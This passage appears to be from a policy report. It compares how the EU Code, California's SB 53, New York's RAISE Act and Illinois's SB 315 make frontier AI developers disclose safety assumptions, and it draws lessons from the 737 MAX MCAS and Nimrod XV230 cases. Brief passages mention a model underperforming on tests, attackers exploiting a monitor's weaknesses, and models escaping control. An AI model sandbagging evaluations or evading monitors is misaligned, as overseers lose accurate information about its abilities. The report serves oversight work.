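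Five samples are not many. Suppose, for illustration, that the model gave up early in 10% of its attempts, so that its score understates its ability. The chance that none of the five samples shows this is

0.9^5 = 0.59

An official who read only the required samples would therefore miss the problem more often than not. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it needs a reason to suspect a problem with a particular test. A clear statement of the developer's assumptions would give it that reason.

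A developer that submits an interim report without delay can also file the full report up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith. The interim report must include the justification and the conditions that would invalidate it, but can leave out the assumptions about use, so the model could be on sale for three weeks before an official reads those assumptions.

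### What the EU keeps from the public

The public gets much less. Signatories publish a summarised Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The published summary must include high-level descriptions of the results and the safeguards, but it need not include the justification, the conditions or the assumptions about use. The Code's publication rule also doesn't require signatories to mark what they have removed.

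Outsiders can also check a developer's claims by testing its models. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, including the version with the fewest safeguards and any chain of thought. A developer normally cannot delay the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator could discover that a model can do more than its developer's tests showed, without reading the developer's assumptions. The duty to give access does not apply to a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks the developer has already assessed.

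In addition to the Model Report, developers must keep a larger file that describes in detail the model's architecture, its evaluations, its safeguards and its place in larger AI systems. They must keep this file for at least ten years after the model goes on the market and show it to the AI Office on request. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. Its powers include demanding information or access to a model and ordering a recall, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu. The file counts as held for audit because an outside authority can demand to see it.

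Developers must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessments, but they don't have to compile them in one place until the AI Office asks. This is a weakness in the file, because a company that compiles its reasons after an accident may find it hard to separate what it believed beforehand from what it has learned since.

### What a Californian summary can leave out

California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on "large" developers, which also have yearly revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model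 helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it approaches ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, safeguards, outside assessment and the risks of using its own models internally. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer must explain whether and how it manages the risk, but can choose how much detail to give.

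Developers may redact documents they publish under SB 53 only where necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Under its voluntary policy, Anthropic must also disclose each redaction, but it only aims to give a reason. A bare "Appendix redacted", as in its Risk Report of February 2026, would probably not satisfy SB 53, because it does not describe the character of the missing text. However, SB 53's redaction rule does not apply to that report if Anthropic published it under its own policy and not to comply with the law.

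A developer can also leave out an assumption without redacting anything, which is a much larger gap in the rule. The law requires a summary of each assessment, and every summary leaves things out. Suppose the internal assessment contains the sentence "We assume that attackers do not know the monitor's weaknesses." If the developer publishes the assessment with that sentence blacked out, it must tell readers that something is missing, explain why, and keep the original. It has none of these duties if it instead writes a two-page summary that never mentions the monitor's weaknesses. A developer that wants to disclose little therefore has a reason to write short summaries and avoid redactions.

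California limits this somewhat by banning developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company could plausibly break this rule by calling a risk low while omitting an assumption that its own staff believe is false. The Attorney General would still have to learn of the omission, most likely from employees who assess or manage these risks. SB 53 protects those employees if they report a violation or a serious danger to the Attorney General.

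Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The published framework must explain how the developer manages internal risks in general, but only officials receive the developer's conclusions about a particular model used internally and any assumptions it chose to mention. OpenAI's training runs and the internal deployment in Google DeepMind's case both raise this kind of risk.

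Fines cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company the law counts as large, so the publicity of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine.

### Who can open the file

SB 53 requires developers to keep the text they redact but doesn't say who may read it. The Attorney General could presumably obtain it during a lawsuit, but the Act gives no official or auditor the right to see it on request, so it is held for audit only in a weak sense.

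Legislators had considered a stronger rule. California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers keep an unredacted safety protocol for as long as the model was available plus five years. It would also have given the Attorney General access to the protocol, according to LegiPlex's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. New York's legislature passed a similar rule in June 2025. *Guide to the RAISE Act* reports that this version let the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division read the full protocol on request.

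New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the entire earlier article with a new one. The new article follows California's law, which contains no right of access like the one in the June 2025 version.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes other changes. The act now defines large developers as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as California does. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and a later one up to $3 million. Enforcement begins in January 2027.

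SB 53 lets the developer discard the redacted text after five years even if people still use the model, while SB 1047 would have required the developer to keep it until five years after the model was withdrawn. This difference has mattered little so far because few frontier models stay in service for five years. It could matter more once companies build models into equipment that is expensive to replace.

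### What an Illinois auditor may see

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Most of it takes effect in January 2027. Many of its definitions and duties repeat California's almost word for word. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of every large developer, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Campaigners had sought audits in both states, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that neither legislature kept them in its final law.

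The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor see everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the unredacted text of whatever the developer has published. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls in detail.

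The Act requires the auditor to assess compliance with one of its sections, not whether the model is safe enough or the developer's assumptions are sound. That section requires developers to follow their own frameworks, forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and allows only necessary redactions. An auditor who reads these requirements broadly would have to check whether a published claim of low risk is misleading because it omits an assumption, while one who reads them narrowly could check only that each required document exists and that staff followed the procedures in it. The Act refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but nobody has yet had to apply such standards to a frontier model under this law. It also does not specify how far auditors may rely on the company's word, which the four assurance levels measure.

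The developer can require the auditor to read confidential material on its premises and forbid it to take notes or copies. These limits are reasonable for details that could help someone steal a model, but they make the audit hard to check later. The auditor must describe the nature of the information it reviewed, and the developer must keep the full audit report. But the Act does not require the developer to keep all the internal papers the auditor read. If the developer later edits or deletes a list of assumptions, the report might be the only evidence of what the list contained.

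Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The developer redacts the auditor's text itself and has to explain the redactions as it would in its own documents. If officials ask for the report, the Act again entitles them only to a redacted version. Legislators seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain the full report, because they exempted it from the state's freedom of information law. But the auditor may be the only outsider entitled to read it in full.

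The EU and Illinois therefore differ in who can read the full text. EU officials can read the whole Model Report, but the public may not be able to tell that the published summary omits something. The public in Illinois can see where the developer has cut the audit report, but a private firm that the developer chooses and pays may have to judge the missing passages alone. Even with the ban on payment by result, that firm has a reason to keep its client happy.

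### Three assumptions under each law

The earlier worked example can illustrate what these duties would mean for a particular claim. Its imaginary developer estimated the yearly risk of catastrophe at 0.00002, assuming 2 serious attempts a year, safeguards that miss 1% of them, and a 0.1% chance that a miss ends in catastrophe.

An EU official should receive all three in some form. The number of attempts is an assumption about use, the miss rate belongs with the limits of the safeguards, and the chance of catastrophe comes from the risk modelling. But the Code lets developers express their risk estimates in words. A developer could report few expected attempts, strong safeguards and "moderate" overall risk. The official could not multiply these words together to find that two modest errors would push the risk past the limit.

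In California, the developer could publish a summary that describes its assessment and reports that the risk was below its limit. SB 53 would not require it to give any of the three numbers. In Illinois, the auditor could ask to see the numbers, although the audit report might mention only that the developer had carried out the assessment it promised in its framework.

In that calculation, the developer also assumed, without noticing, that people who get past the safeguards are no more dangerous than people who don't. No disclosure rule can make a company list an assumption it is unaware of, so somebody else has to see the calculation to find such an assumption. Of the laws compared here, only the EU's requires the developer to send an authority the results of its risk modelling.

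### What OpenAI published

OpenAI's 20-page Frontier Governance Framework serves as both the complete framework that California requires and the public summary of a longer framework under the EU Code. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a draft for an imaginary developer, had already shown that one document could address both sets of rules. In a post of 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond current legal requirements.

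OpenAI states several of the framework's assumptions plainly. It treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since better software or techniques may reveal more later. It also gives biological threats priority over nuclear ones, partly because building a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and materials that are hard to obtain. Because OpenAI discloses this reasoning, readers can challenge the assumption that these barriers will hold.

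OpenAI's scale for weapons risks places a model in the middle tier if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. If OpenAI had instead compared each model with whatever was already on sale, small steps could have added up to a large increase in risk without any model reaching the tier. Readers can tell that the scale avoids this problem only because OpenAI published the year.

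The framework omits the most important assumptions, which are the foreseeable conditions under which OpenAI's justification for accepting a model's risks may fail. OpenAI says, in words very close to the Code's, that it documents both the justification and these conditions. The conditions would differ from model to model, so a general framework may be the wrong place for them. OpenAI also promises to publish "details of these assessments" in system cards or other reports when it launches a model, but it doesn't promise to include the conditions. The public therefore knows that OpenAI lists these conditions for each model, but has no right to read them.

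OpenAI also words one duty more loosely than the Code. The Code requires a signatory to send the AI Office a new Model Report for its most capable models every six months. The signatory can skip this if the model's capabilities, its tendencies and what it has access to have not changed. OpenAI says it will skip an update if the model's capabilities have not "materially" changed. If a model gained access to more tools but its underlying ability stayed the same, the Code would require a new report, but OpenAI's wording might not, even though wider access can make an assumption about use false. The difference may be small in practice, because OpenAI says elsewhere that it will update the report if the model's use, or its integration into OpenAI's own systems, materially increases risk.

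### How the published frameworks scored

Frameworks vary widely in how much they commit a company to. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, one of which is whether a company clearly outlines its underlying assumptions. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

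These totals combine many subjects, so a low total does not show that a company hid its assumptions. But every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept, and readers cannot work out which assumptions are key without knowing that limit. In the worked example, the 20% miss rate was decisive because the limit was 0.0001. If the developer had promised only to keep the risk "acceptable", outsiders could not have told whether the miss rate mattered.

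Stelling and colleagues also object to phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in promises about serious steps like pausing development. OpenAI's later framework uses similar wording, for example that OpenAI "may solicit" advice from outside experts. An auditor in Illinois checking compliance with that sentence would find that OpenAI had complied whether or not it had asked anyone.

The grades deserve some caution. The graders are from SaferAI, a research group, and three of them helped write the model framework on which they based their criteria. They scored companies' written promises, which may differ from what the companies do, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The grades also predate OpenAI's new framework and Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. Even so, it seems significant that no company came close to 54%, a standard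 made up entirely of promises that at least one company was already making.

### How much detail to require

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, Marta Ziosi and eleven others, describes the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices that will shape California's law for years. The writers support the law's basic bargain, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies check their claims. They also warn that the state may lock in methods that do not work if it sets rules too early, and may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits.

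This bargain requires more disclosure than it may seem to. An official can check a claim that a safeguard blocks 99% of attacks only if the company reveals which attacks it tried and which it assumed nobody would try. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the California office that receives the companies' filings. Their experience is useful, but both now have a direct interest in what companies must disclose.

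SB 53 gives companies a reason to stay vague, because a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework can face a fine. A company that promises to repeat its tests every 60 days breaks the law if it takes 70, so promising to test "as appropriate" is much safer. Stelling and colleagues write that it remains unclear what would count as a violation, which probably makes cautious lawyers prefer general wording. This is an argument against relying on companies to volunteer detail. If the law required the same detail from every company, none could reduce its legal risk by leaving it out.

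A stronger objection is that the law could fix methods too early. A test that was demanding last year may be trivial for this year's models, and a law that named the test would oblige companies to keep running it. Details of safeguards can also help attackers, and long reports take time that small firms may not have. The EU already lets smaller companies give less detail in their Model Reports. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be sensible while the technology is so uncertain, but point out that it limits what outsiders can judge in advance.

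These objections apply mostly to methods and much less to assumptions. A legislature could require developers to state what they assume about attackers, tests and safeguards without telling them how to test. Developers would update the statement as their models changed. Those that have signed the EU Code already prepare something similar for the AI Office, so publishing an edited version would take little extra work.

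A harder problem is that companies might meet such a rule with empty statements. "We assume that our evaluations are representative" would satisfy a careless regulator without helping anyone. The British defence ministry requires an assumption to be a single statement that is either true or false. That requirement would exclude some of these, but a company could choose assumptions that are true and unimportant. Someone with access to the full argument would still have to check that the company had published the important ones.

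Federal policy may limit what the American states can require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that an executive order from President Trump directs agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", and that the New York and California laws could be prime targets. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A state that demanded more detail would make its law look more burdensome. Illinois has tried to protect its audits by accepting compliance with a federal law as a substitute only if that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to its own.

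California has also not explicitly given any agency the power to decide how detailed a framework must be. From January 2027, its Department of Technology will advise the legislature every year on whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The law does not require similar advice on what those developers should disclose.

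## Aircraft: the 737 MAX and the Nimrod

American states are only starting to decide which parts of an AI developer's safety file outsiders should read. The aircraft industry and its regulators settled this question for software decades ago. The manufacturer sends the authority a few short documents and keeps everything else ready for inspection. This works reasonably well for software, but software is only part of an aircraft's safety argument, and Boeing's most important assumption about the 737 MAX was in another part.

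### The documents an authority receives

DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets out how to develop software for civil aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way of showing that software is fit to fly, though it isn't law. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, a manufacturer that uses the standard should meet every objective for the software's level and produce all the associated records. Levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26.

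DO-178C describes 22 kinds of record, but section 9.3 requires the manufacturer to submit only three. eInfochips' *Understanding DO-178C Certification Artifacts and Software Life Cycle Data Items* lists those three.

| Document | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Plan for Software Aspects of Certification | What the system does, which level the manufacturer proposes for each function and why, and how it intends to comply |
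| Software Configuration Index | Exactly which files, in which versions, make up the software |
| Software Accomplishment Summary | What the manufacturer did, where it departed from the plan, and which known faults remain |

The plan comes early, so the authority can object before most of the work is done, and the summary comes at the end. StrictDoc's template for the summary, *Software Accomplishment Summary*, has separate headings for the change history, the software's status and a statement of compliance. Under "status", the manufacturer describes the faults it has not fixed and explains why the aircraft can fly with them.

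The requirements, code, test results and minutes of reviews stay with the manufacturer. The authority may inspect them or ask for copies, so they count as held for audit. (American nuclear regulators are stricter, and want whatever they rely on to be on the record.)

An official who reads the three documents learns what the manufacturer promised, what it built and what is still wrong with it. But the software's level comes from the aircraft's safety assessment, in which engineers rate how bad each failure would be. A "major" failure normally calls for level C and a catastrophic one for level A. If a rating rests on a false assumption, the manufacturer can meet every objective for a level that is too low.

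### Four seconds

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft met the oncoming air at a steep angle. Boeing countered this with a software function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to bring the nose down. MCAS acted without a command from the pilots and relied on a single sensor to measure the angle. A Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading had set off MCAS repeatedly.

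Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and respond correctly within about four seconds. The figure comes from FAA guidance for test flights, which often allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities, says that manufacturers seem to have turned this guidance into an assumption about ordinary pilots. Unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on a routine flight does not know which fault is coming. A NASA study found that working airline pilots took substantially longer than the guidance allows, even when they expected the event.

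The panel found no studies that supported the FAA's times, and noted that manufacturers had to justify their recognition time only if it was shorter than one second. A company could adopt the standard figure without evidence, which is probably one reason the figure lasted so long.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), shows how the assumption entered Boeing's analysis. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could override it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the force on the control column and would follow the procedures they had memorised. Boeing told the NTSB that it used these assumptions for all its models. They were consistent with FAA requirements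 and guidance.

Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure can make an aircraft harder to control or increase the crew's workload, but should not cause a crash. If Boeing had rated an unwanted activation as catastrophic, it could hardly have justified relying on one sensor, because designers try to ensure that no single failure can cause a catastrophe.

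Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching how pilots responded. It did not simulate the sensor fault that could have caused the movement, so the pilots did not get the other warnings such a fault sets off. In both accidents, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall while alerts showed that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The test conditions therefore made the assumption more likely to hold.

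The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew survived the same fault on the same aircraft. The pilots countered several activations before they noticed what was happening and switched off the electric trim. When they switched it back on, the problem returned, so they switched it off again and left it off. They did roughly what Boeing expected, but not immediately.

Boeing also relied on an assumption about how often the aircraft would be in certain flight conditions. For an MCAS failure that Boeing rated "hazardous", the probability had to be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing's analysis took the chance of being in the relevant conditions as 1 in 1,000, so the system itself could fail as often as 1 time in 10,000:

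0.001 × 0.0001 = 0.0000001

The Joint Authorities Technical Review says this is not the industry's standard approach, and that the guidance Boeing used was meant for choosing test flights. A reader told only that Boeing had met the target would not know that one assumption had made the equipment requirement a thousand times easier to meet.

### From 0.6 to 2.5 degrees

In March 2016, a year before certification, Boeing's test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly as it neared a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and raised the limit on how far it could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. If that rate applied to both versions, the longest activation went from about two seconds to about nine, which made the pilot's reaction time much more important.

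| Pilot responds after | Movement with the 0.6° limit | Movement with the 2.5° limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.54° | 0.54° |
| 4 seconds | 0.6° | 1.08° |
| 10 seconds | 0.6° | 2.5° |

The stabiliser stopped after little more than two seconds under the old limit, so a pilot who reacted slowly would have found it in the same position as one who reacted promptly, although the aircraft would have gained more speed. Under the new limit, a pilot who took ten seconds to react had more than twice as much movement to undo as one who took four.

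MCAS could also activate again five seconds after the pilots had used their trim switches. Boeing concluded that several activations were no worse than one, because the crew would fully undo each before the next. If the crew undid only 2 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser would be 2 degrees out of place after four activations and corrections, and the next activation could add another 2.5. On the Lion Air flight, MCAS moved the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements.

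A Boeing engineer had described this danger in June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble with repeated activations. The engineer wrote that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, but did not think this was a safety issue. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes the exchange. The staff judge both Boeing and the FAA harshly, but they had an estimated 600,000 pages of documents to draw on.

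Boeing kept the "major" rating after the redesign. It told the NTSB that pilots had re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator and found no reason to change the rating. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented safety analysis of any version of MCAS after the one that worked only at high speed. Boeing had reasoned that high speed was the critical case, so extending MCAS to low speeds did not require revising the analysis. Both accounts can be true, since pilots can confirm a rating in a simulator without anyone updating the written analysis. An inspector who opened the file, however, would have found an analysis of a version that Boeing no longer intended to sell.

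### The ten-second test

Boeing had evidence that the four-second assumption could fail. CBS News reported that test data from as early as 2012 showed one Boeing pilot taking more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator. In July 2015, Boeing added the result to a "coordination sheet", its internal record of the requirements for MCAS. The sheet listed a typical reaction time of about four seconds and classed a reaction slower than ten seconds as "catastrophic" because the pilot could not stop the aircraft from gaining too much speed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing updated the sheet six times by 2018, repeated the result each time and never shared it with the FAA.

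American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to a manufacturer's own staff, who are supposed to act for the agency as authorised representatives. Four of these representatives knew about the slow response, but the committee found no evidence that they had reported it, according to Krisher (2020). The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on Boeing employees in such roles. They were expected to try to resolve difficult questions inside Boeing before taking them to the FAA's engineers.

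The FAA had written the guidance on pilots' reactions itself, so it hardly needed Boeing to tell it about the assumption, but it lacked Boeing's evidence of what happened when the assumption failed. An official who reads "we assume a response within four seconds" may think it a reasonable convention. An official who also reads that a ten-second response could destroy the aircraft has a reason to ask how many pilots take ten seconds. The manufacturer therefore needs to disclose both a key assumption and the consequence of its being wrong.

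One slow response in a simulator was enough to show that much depended on the assumption about how quickly pilots would respond. It was weak evidence about pilots in general, and Boeing's engineers may have considered it an outlier, but the research on reaction times suggests that slow responses are common. Boeing could have tested more pilots, with all the alerts sounding.

### What the FAA saw

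The FAA received a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, but the details, including important assumptions, stayed in the coordination sheets. The Joint Authorities Technical Review says the summary arrived much too late for the FAA to influence the design. Boeing also kept the assumptions apart from the database where it managed many of its requirements, and the panel saw no obvious process for checking that the assumptions remained valid as the design changed. So the FAA was not shown the assumption about pilots, and a Boeing engineer revising MCAS would not necessarily have come across it either.

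Descriptions of MCAS were spread across several documents that went to different groups within the FAA. The agency also had few people to put them together. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while Boeing had about 1,500 people doing delegated work. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the MAX. It initially kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated the first in December 2016 and the second in January 2017, two months before certification.

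Boeing also had a reason to keep attention away from MCAS. In 2013, employees proposed describing it as an addition to the existing speed trim system, because calling it a "new function" might mean more certification and training work. On 30 March 2016, about three hours after senior managers approved the redesign, a Boeing pilot asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the Boeing pilot knew about it. Most airline pilots first heard of MCAS after the Lion Air crash.

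Boeing gave the committee a different account. It said it had repeatedly told the FAA and foreign regulators that MCAS had changed and now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen the expanded version during test flights. This may well be true, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review agrees that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS. But officials could know about the new operating range without knowing that the rating depended on pilots reacting quickly, or that a slow reaction had proved catastrophic in a test. Boeing later acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

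It's hard to show that Boeing broke a certification rule by keeping the assumption in its files. In January 2019 an FAA office began reviewing how the agency had certified MCAS. According to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* (2020), the office's draft found that Boeing had complied with every requirement, but implied that Boeing's and the FAA's assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty. FAA managers were still reading the draft when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed.

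Indonesia's accident investigators reached a similar view in their final report of October 2019. They listed the assumptions about pilots among the causes of the Lion Air crash and found them consistent with industry guidelines but incorrect. They concluded that these assumptions, together with an incomplete review of what else would be happening in the cockpit, had made reliance on one sensor seem acceptable. The other causes they listed included a replacement sensor that a repair shop had set wrongly and the previous crew's failure to record everything that went wrong on their flight.

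Better disclosure might not have been enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believes that the FAA would probably have required a safer design if it had been more involved. But nine days after the Lion Air crash, when the FAA knew that MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly, it still relied on pilots. It sent airlines a notice listing possible symptoms and told crews to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It removed the name MCAS because it thought an unfamiliar term might confuse pilots. The Ethiopian crew did switch off the electric trim, but the aircraft was already out of trim and they could not recover it.

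### What the new rules require

In September 2019 the NTSB recommended that Boeing and other airliner manufacturers reassess every case in which they had relied on pilots to respond quickly, this time taking all the alerts into account. It also wanted the FAA to develop better ways to test such assumptions, then require manufacturers to use them and document the results. The Joint Authorities Technical Review includes a recommendation that the FAA know about all design assumptions and demand substantive support for them. Panel members could make recommendations without the others' agreement, so this may not have been everyone's view.

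In its review of the MAX, FAA (2022) treats MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its control over the stabiliser as three separate safety issues. Each had seemed tolerable only because Boeing expected pilots to react in time. Boeing's redesign compares readings from two sensors.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers of large airliners must now give the FAA "safety critical information", even if the agency has delegated the work to the manufacturer's staff. This includes:

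- how any system that acts on the flight controls without a command from the crew works, and how it can fail;
- any failure or operating condition that the manufacturer expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
- any poor handling that the manufacturer corrects with software in order to meet the rules;
- the system safety assessments for these systems.

A manufacturer must also report new information or design changes that would materially alter what it has already submitted. A knowing violation can cost it up to $1 million. Flight manuals must describe any system that acts without a command from the crew and explain what pilots should do if it fails.

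Under this law, Boeing would have had to send the FAA the full safety assessment for MCAS and report the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The ten-second result should count as well, since Boeing's sheet called the outcome catastrophic. A manufacturer might argue that the result showed a slow pilot rather than a catastrophic failure, but that argument would be risky after the MAX.

The Act mostly requires information about failures and designs, and does not require a general list of assumptions. But it does cover assumptions about human factors, meaning how people interact with the aircraft. The FAA must review and validate these assumptions before delegating a finding of compliance or the review of a safety assessment, unless the task is routine. This protects more than disclosure alone, because an official has to decide whether the assumption is sound. But the official needs enough time and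 knowledge to do that, which a small office may not have.

The FAA then issued a new rule on system safety assessments in August 2024. An advisory group had recommended most of the changes more than twenty years earlier, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review had called the guidance still in use by manufacturers "geriatric". The rule states explicitly that no single failure may have catastrophic results. It also limits hidden faults, which nobody notices until a second fault makes them dangerous. If a manufacturer's assessment depends on the assumption that mechanics will check for such a fault after a set number of flying hours, the inspection must go into the mandatory maintenance instructions, so that the airline has to carry it out.

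By itself, the 2024 rule would probably not have caught the problem with MCAS. Its ban on single failures applies only to failures that the manufacturer rates catastrophic. Boeing had rated the MCAS failure "major" because of its assumption about pilots, so someone would still have had to challenge that rating.

### The Nimrod's safety case

The Royal Air Force began flying the Nimrod, a British patrol aircraft, in 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), a government-commissioned investigation by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and caught fire on a very hot air duct. Engineers had created this hazard over many years by adding a duct for a cooling system and, later, equipment for refuelling in flight.

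The Ministry of Defence had commissioned a safety case that should have found this hazard. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the work between 2001 and 2005 for the ministry's Nimrod project team, which had the defence company QinetiQ as its independent adviser. BAE left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". The fire hazard that probably destroyed XV230 was both open and unclassified.

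Haddon-Cave called the Nimrod safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that at meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the work and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open or unclassified. QinetiQ's staff supported signing off the work although they had not read BAE's reports. The project team accepted the work, and later rated the fire hazard "tolerable" on what Haddon-Cave considered a badly flawed basis.

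He blamed much of this on a belief, shared by everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. People who believe this have little reason to look hard for hazards and tend to treat an open hazard as unfinished paperwork. Nobody had stated the belief as an assumption to test, although the whole exercise depended on it.

A good record proves little about rare events, as with the clean sample of transcripts in the OpenAI example. If a fleet has flown, say, 300,000 hours without a fatal fire, the same arithmetic lets the operator be fairly confident only that such fires are rarer than about 1 in 100,000 hours. The target for civil airliners is about 1 in a billion hours for each catastrophic failure. Even the weaker figure assumes that the aircraft hasn't changed. Every modification weakens the evidence from earlier flights, and the Nimrod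 was aging and had been modified in the part where the fire started. A hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod in November 2004. That aircraft landed safely, but the incident should have made people doubt that a long record was enough.

### Whether a shorter file would have helped

Haddon-Cave thought that British military safety cases in general had become too long, too hard to understand and too remote from the people who flew the aircraft. Contractors wrote them, auditors checked the process rather than the content, and the volumes sat on shelves. He wanted future cases to be succinct, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand, "document-lite" and "home-grown", meaning that the organisation running the aircraft should do more of the work itself. The ministry rejected his proposal to rename them "risk cases", but in 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate aircraft safety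 more independently of the people buying and operating the aircraft.

His criticism of length is convincing, but length was only part of the problem. QinetiQ could have found the open hazards by reading BAE's reports. The people at the 2004 meetings relied on a short account of the work, and that account left out the most important fact. Even a twenty-page report could have omitted the number of open hazards. A rule requiring the first page to state how many hazards remain open, and which of them could be catastrophic, would have addressed the problem more directly.

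A duty of disclosure like the one Congress passed in 2020 would have added little for the Nimrod's reviewers, who were already entitled to see everything. They needed someone who expected to find a fault and would keep looking. The FAA's officials had less chance of finding the assumption behind MCAS, however sceptical they were, because Boeing held the evidence and they had no particular reason to ask for it. Haddon-Cave's advice to keep documents short would not have helped them either, because they had already received a short document and the assumption was in the longer one behind it.

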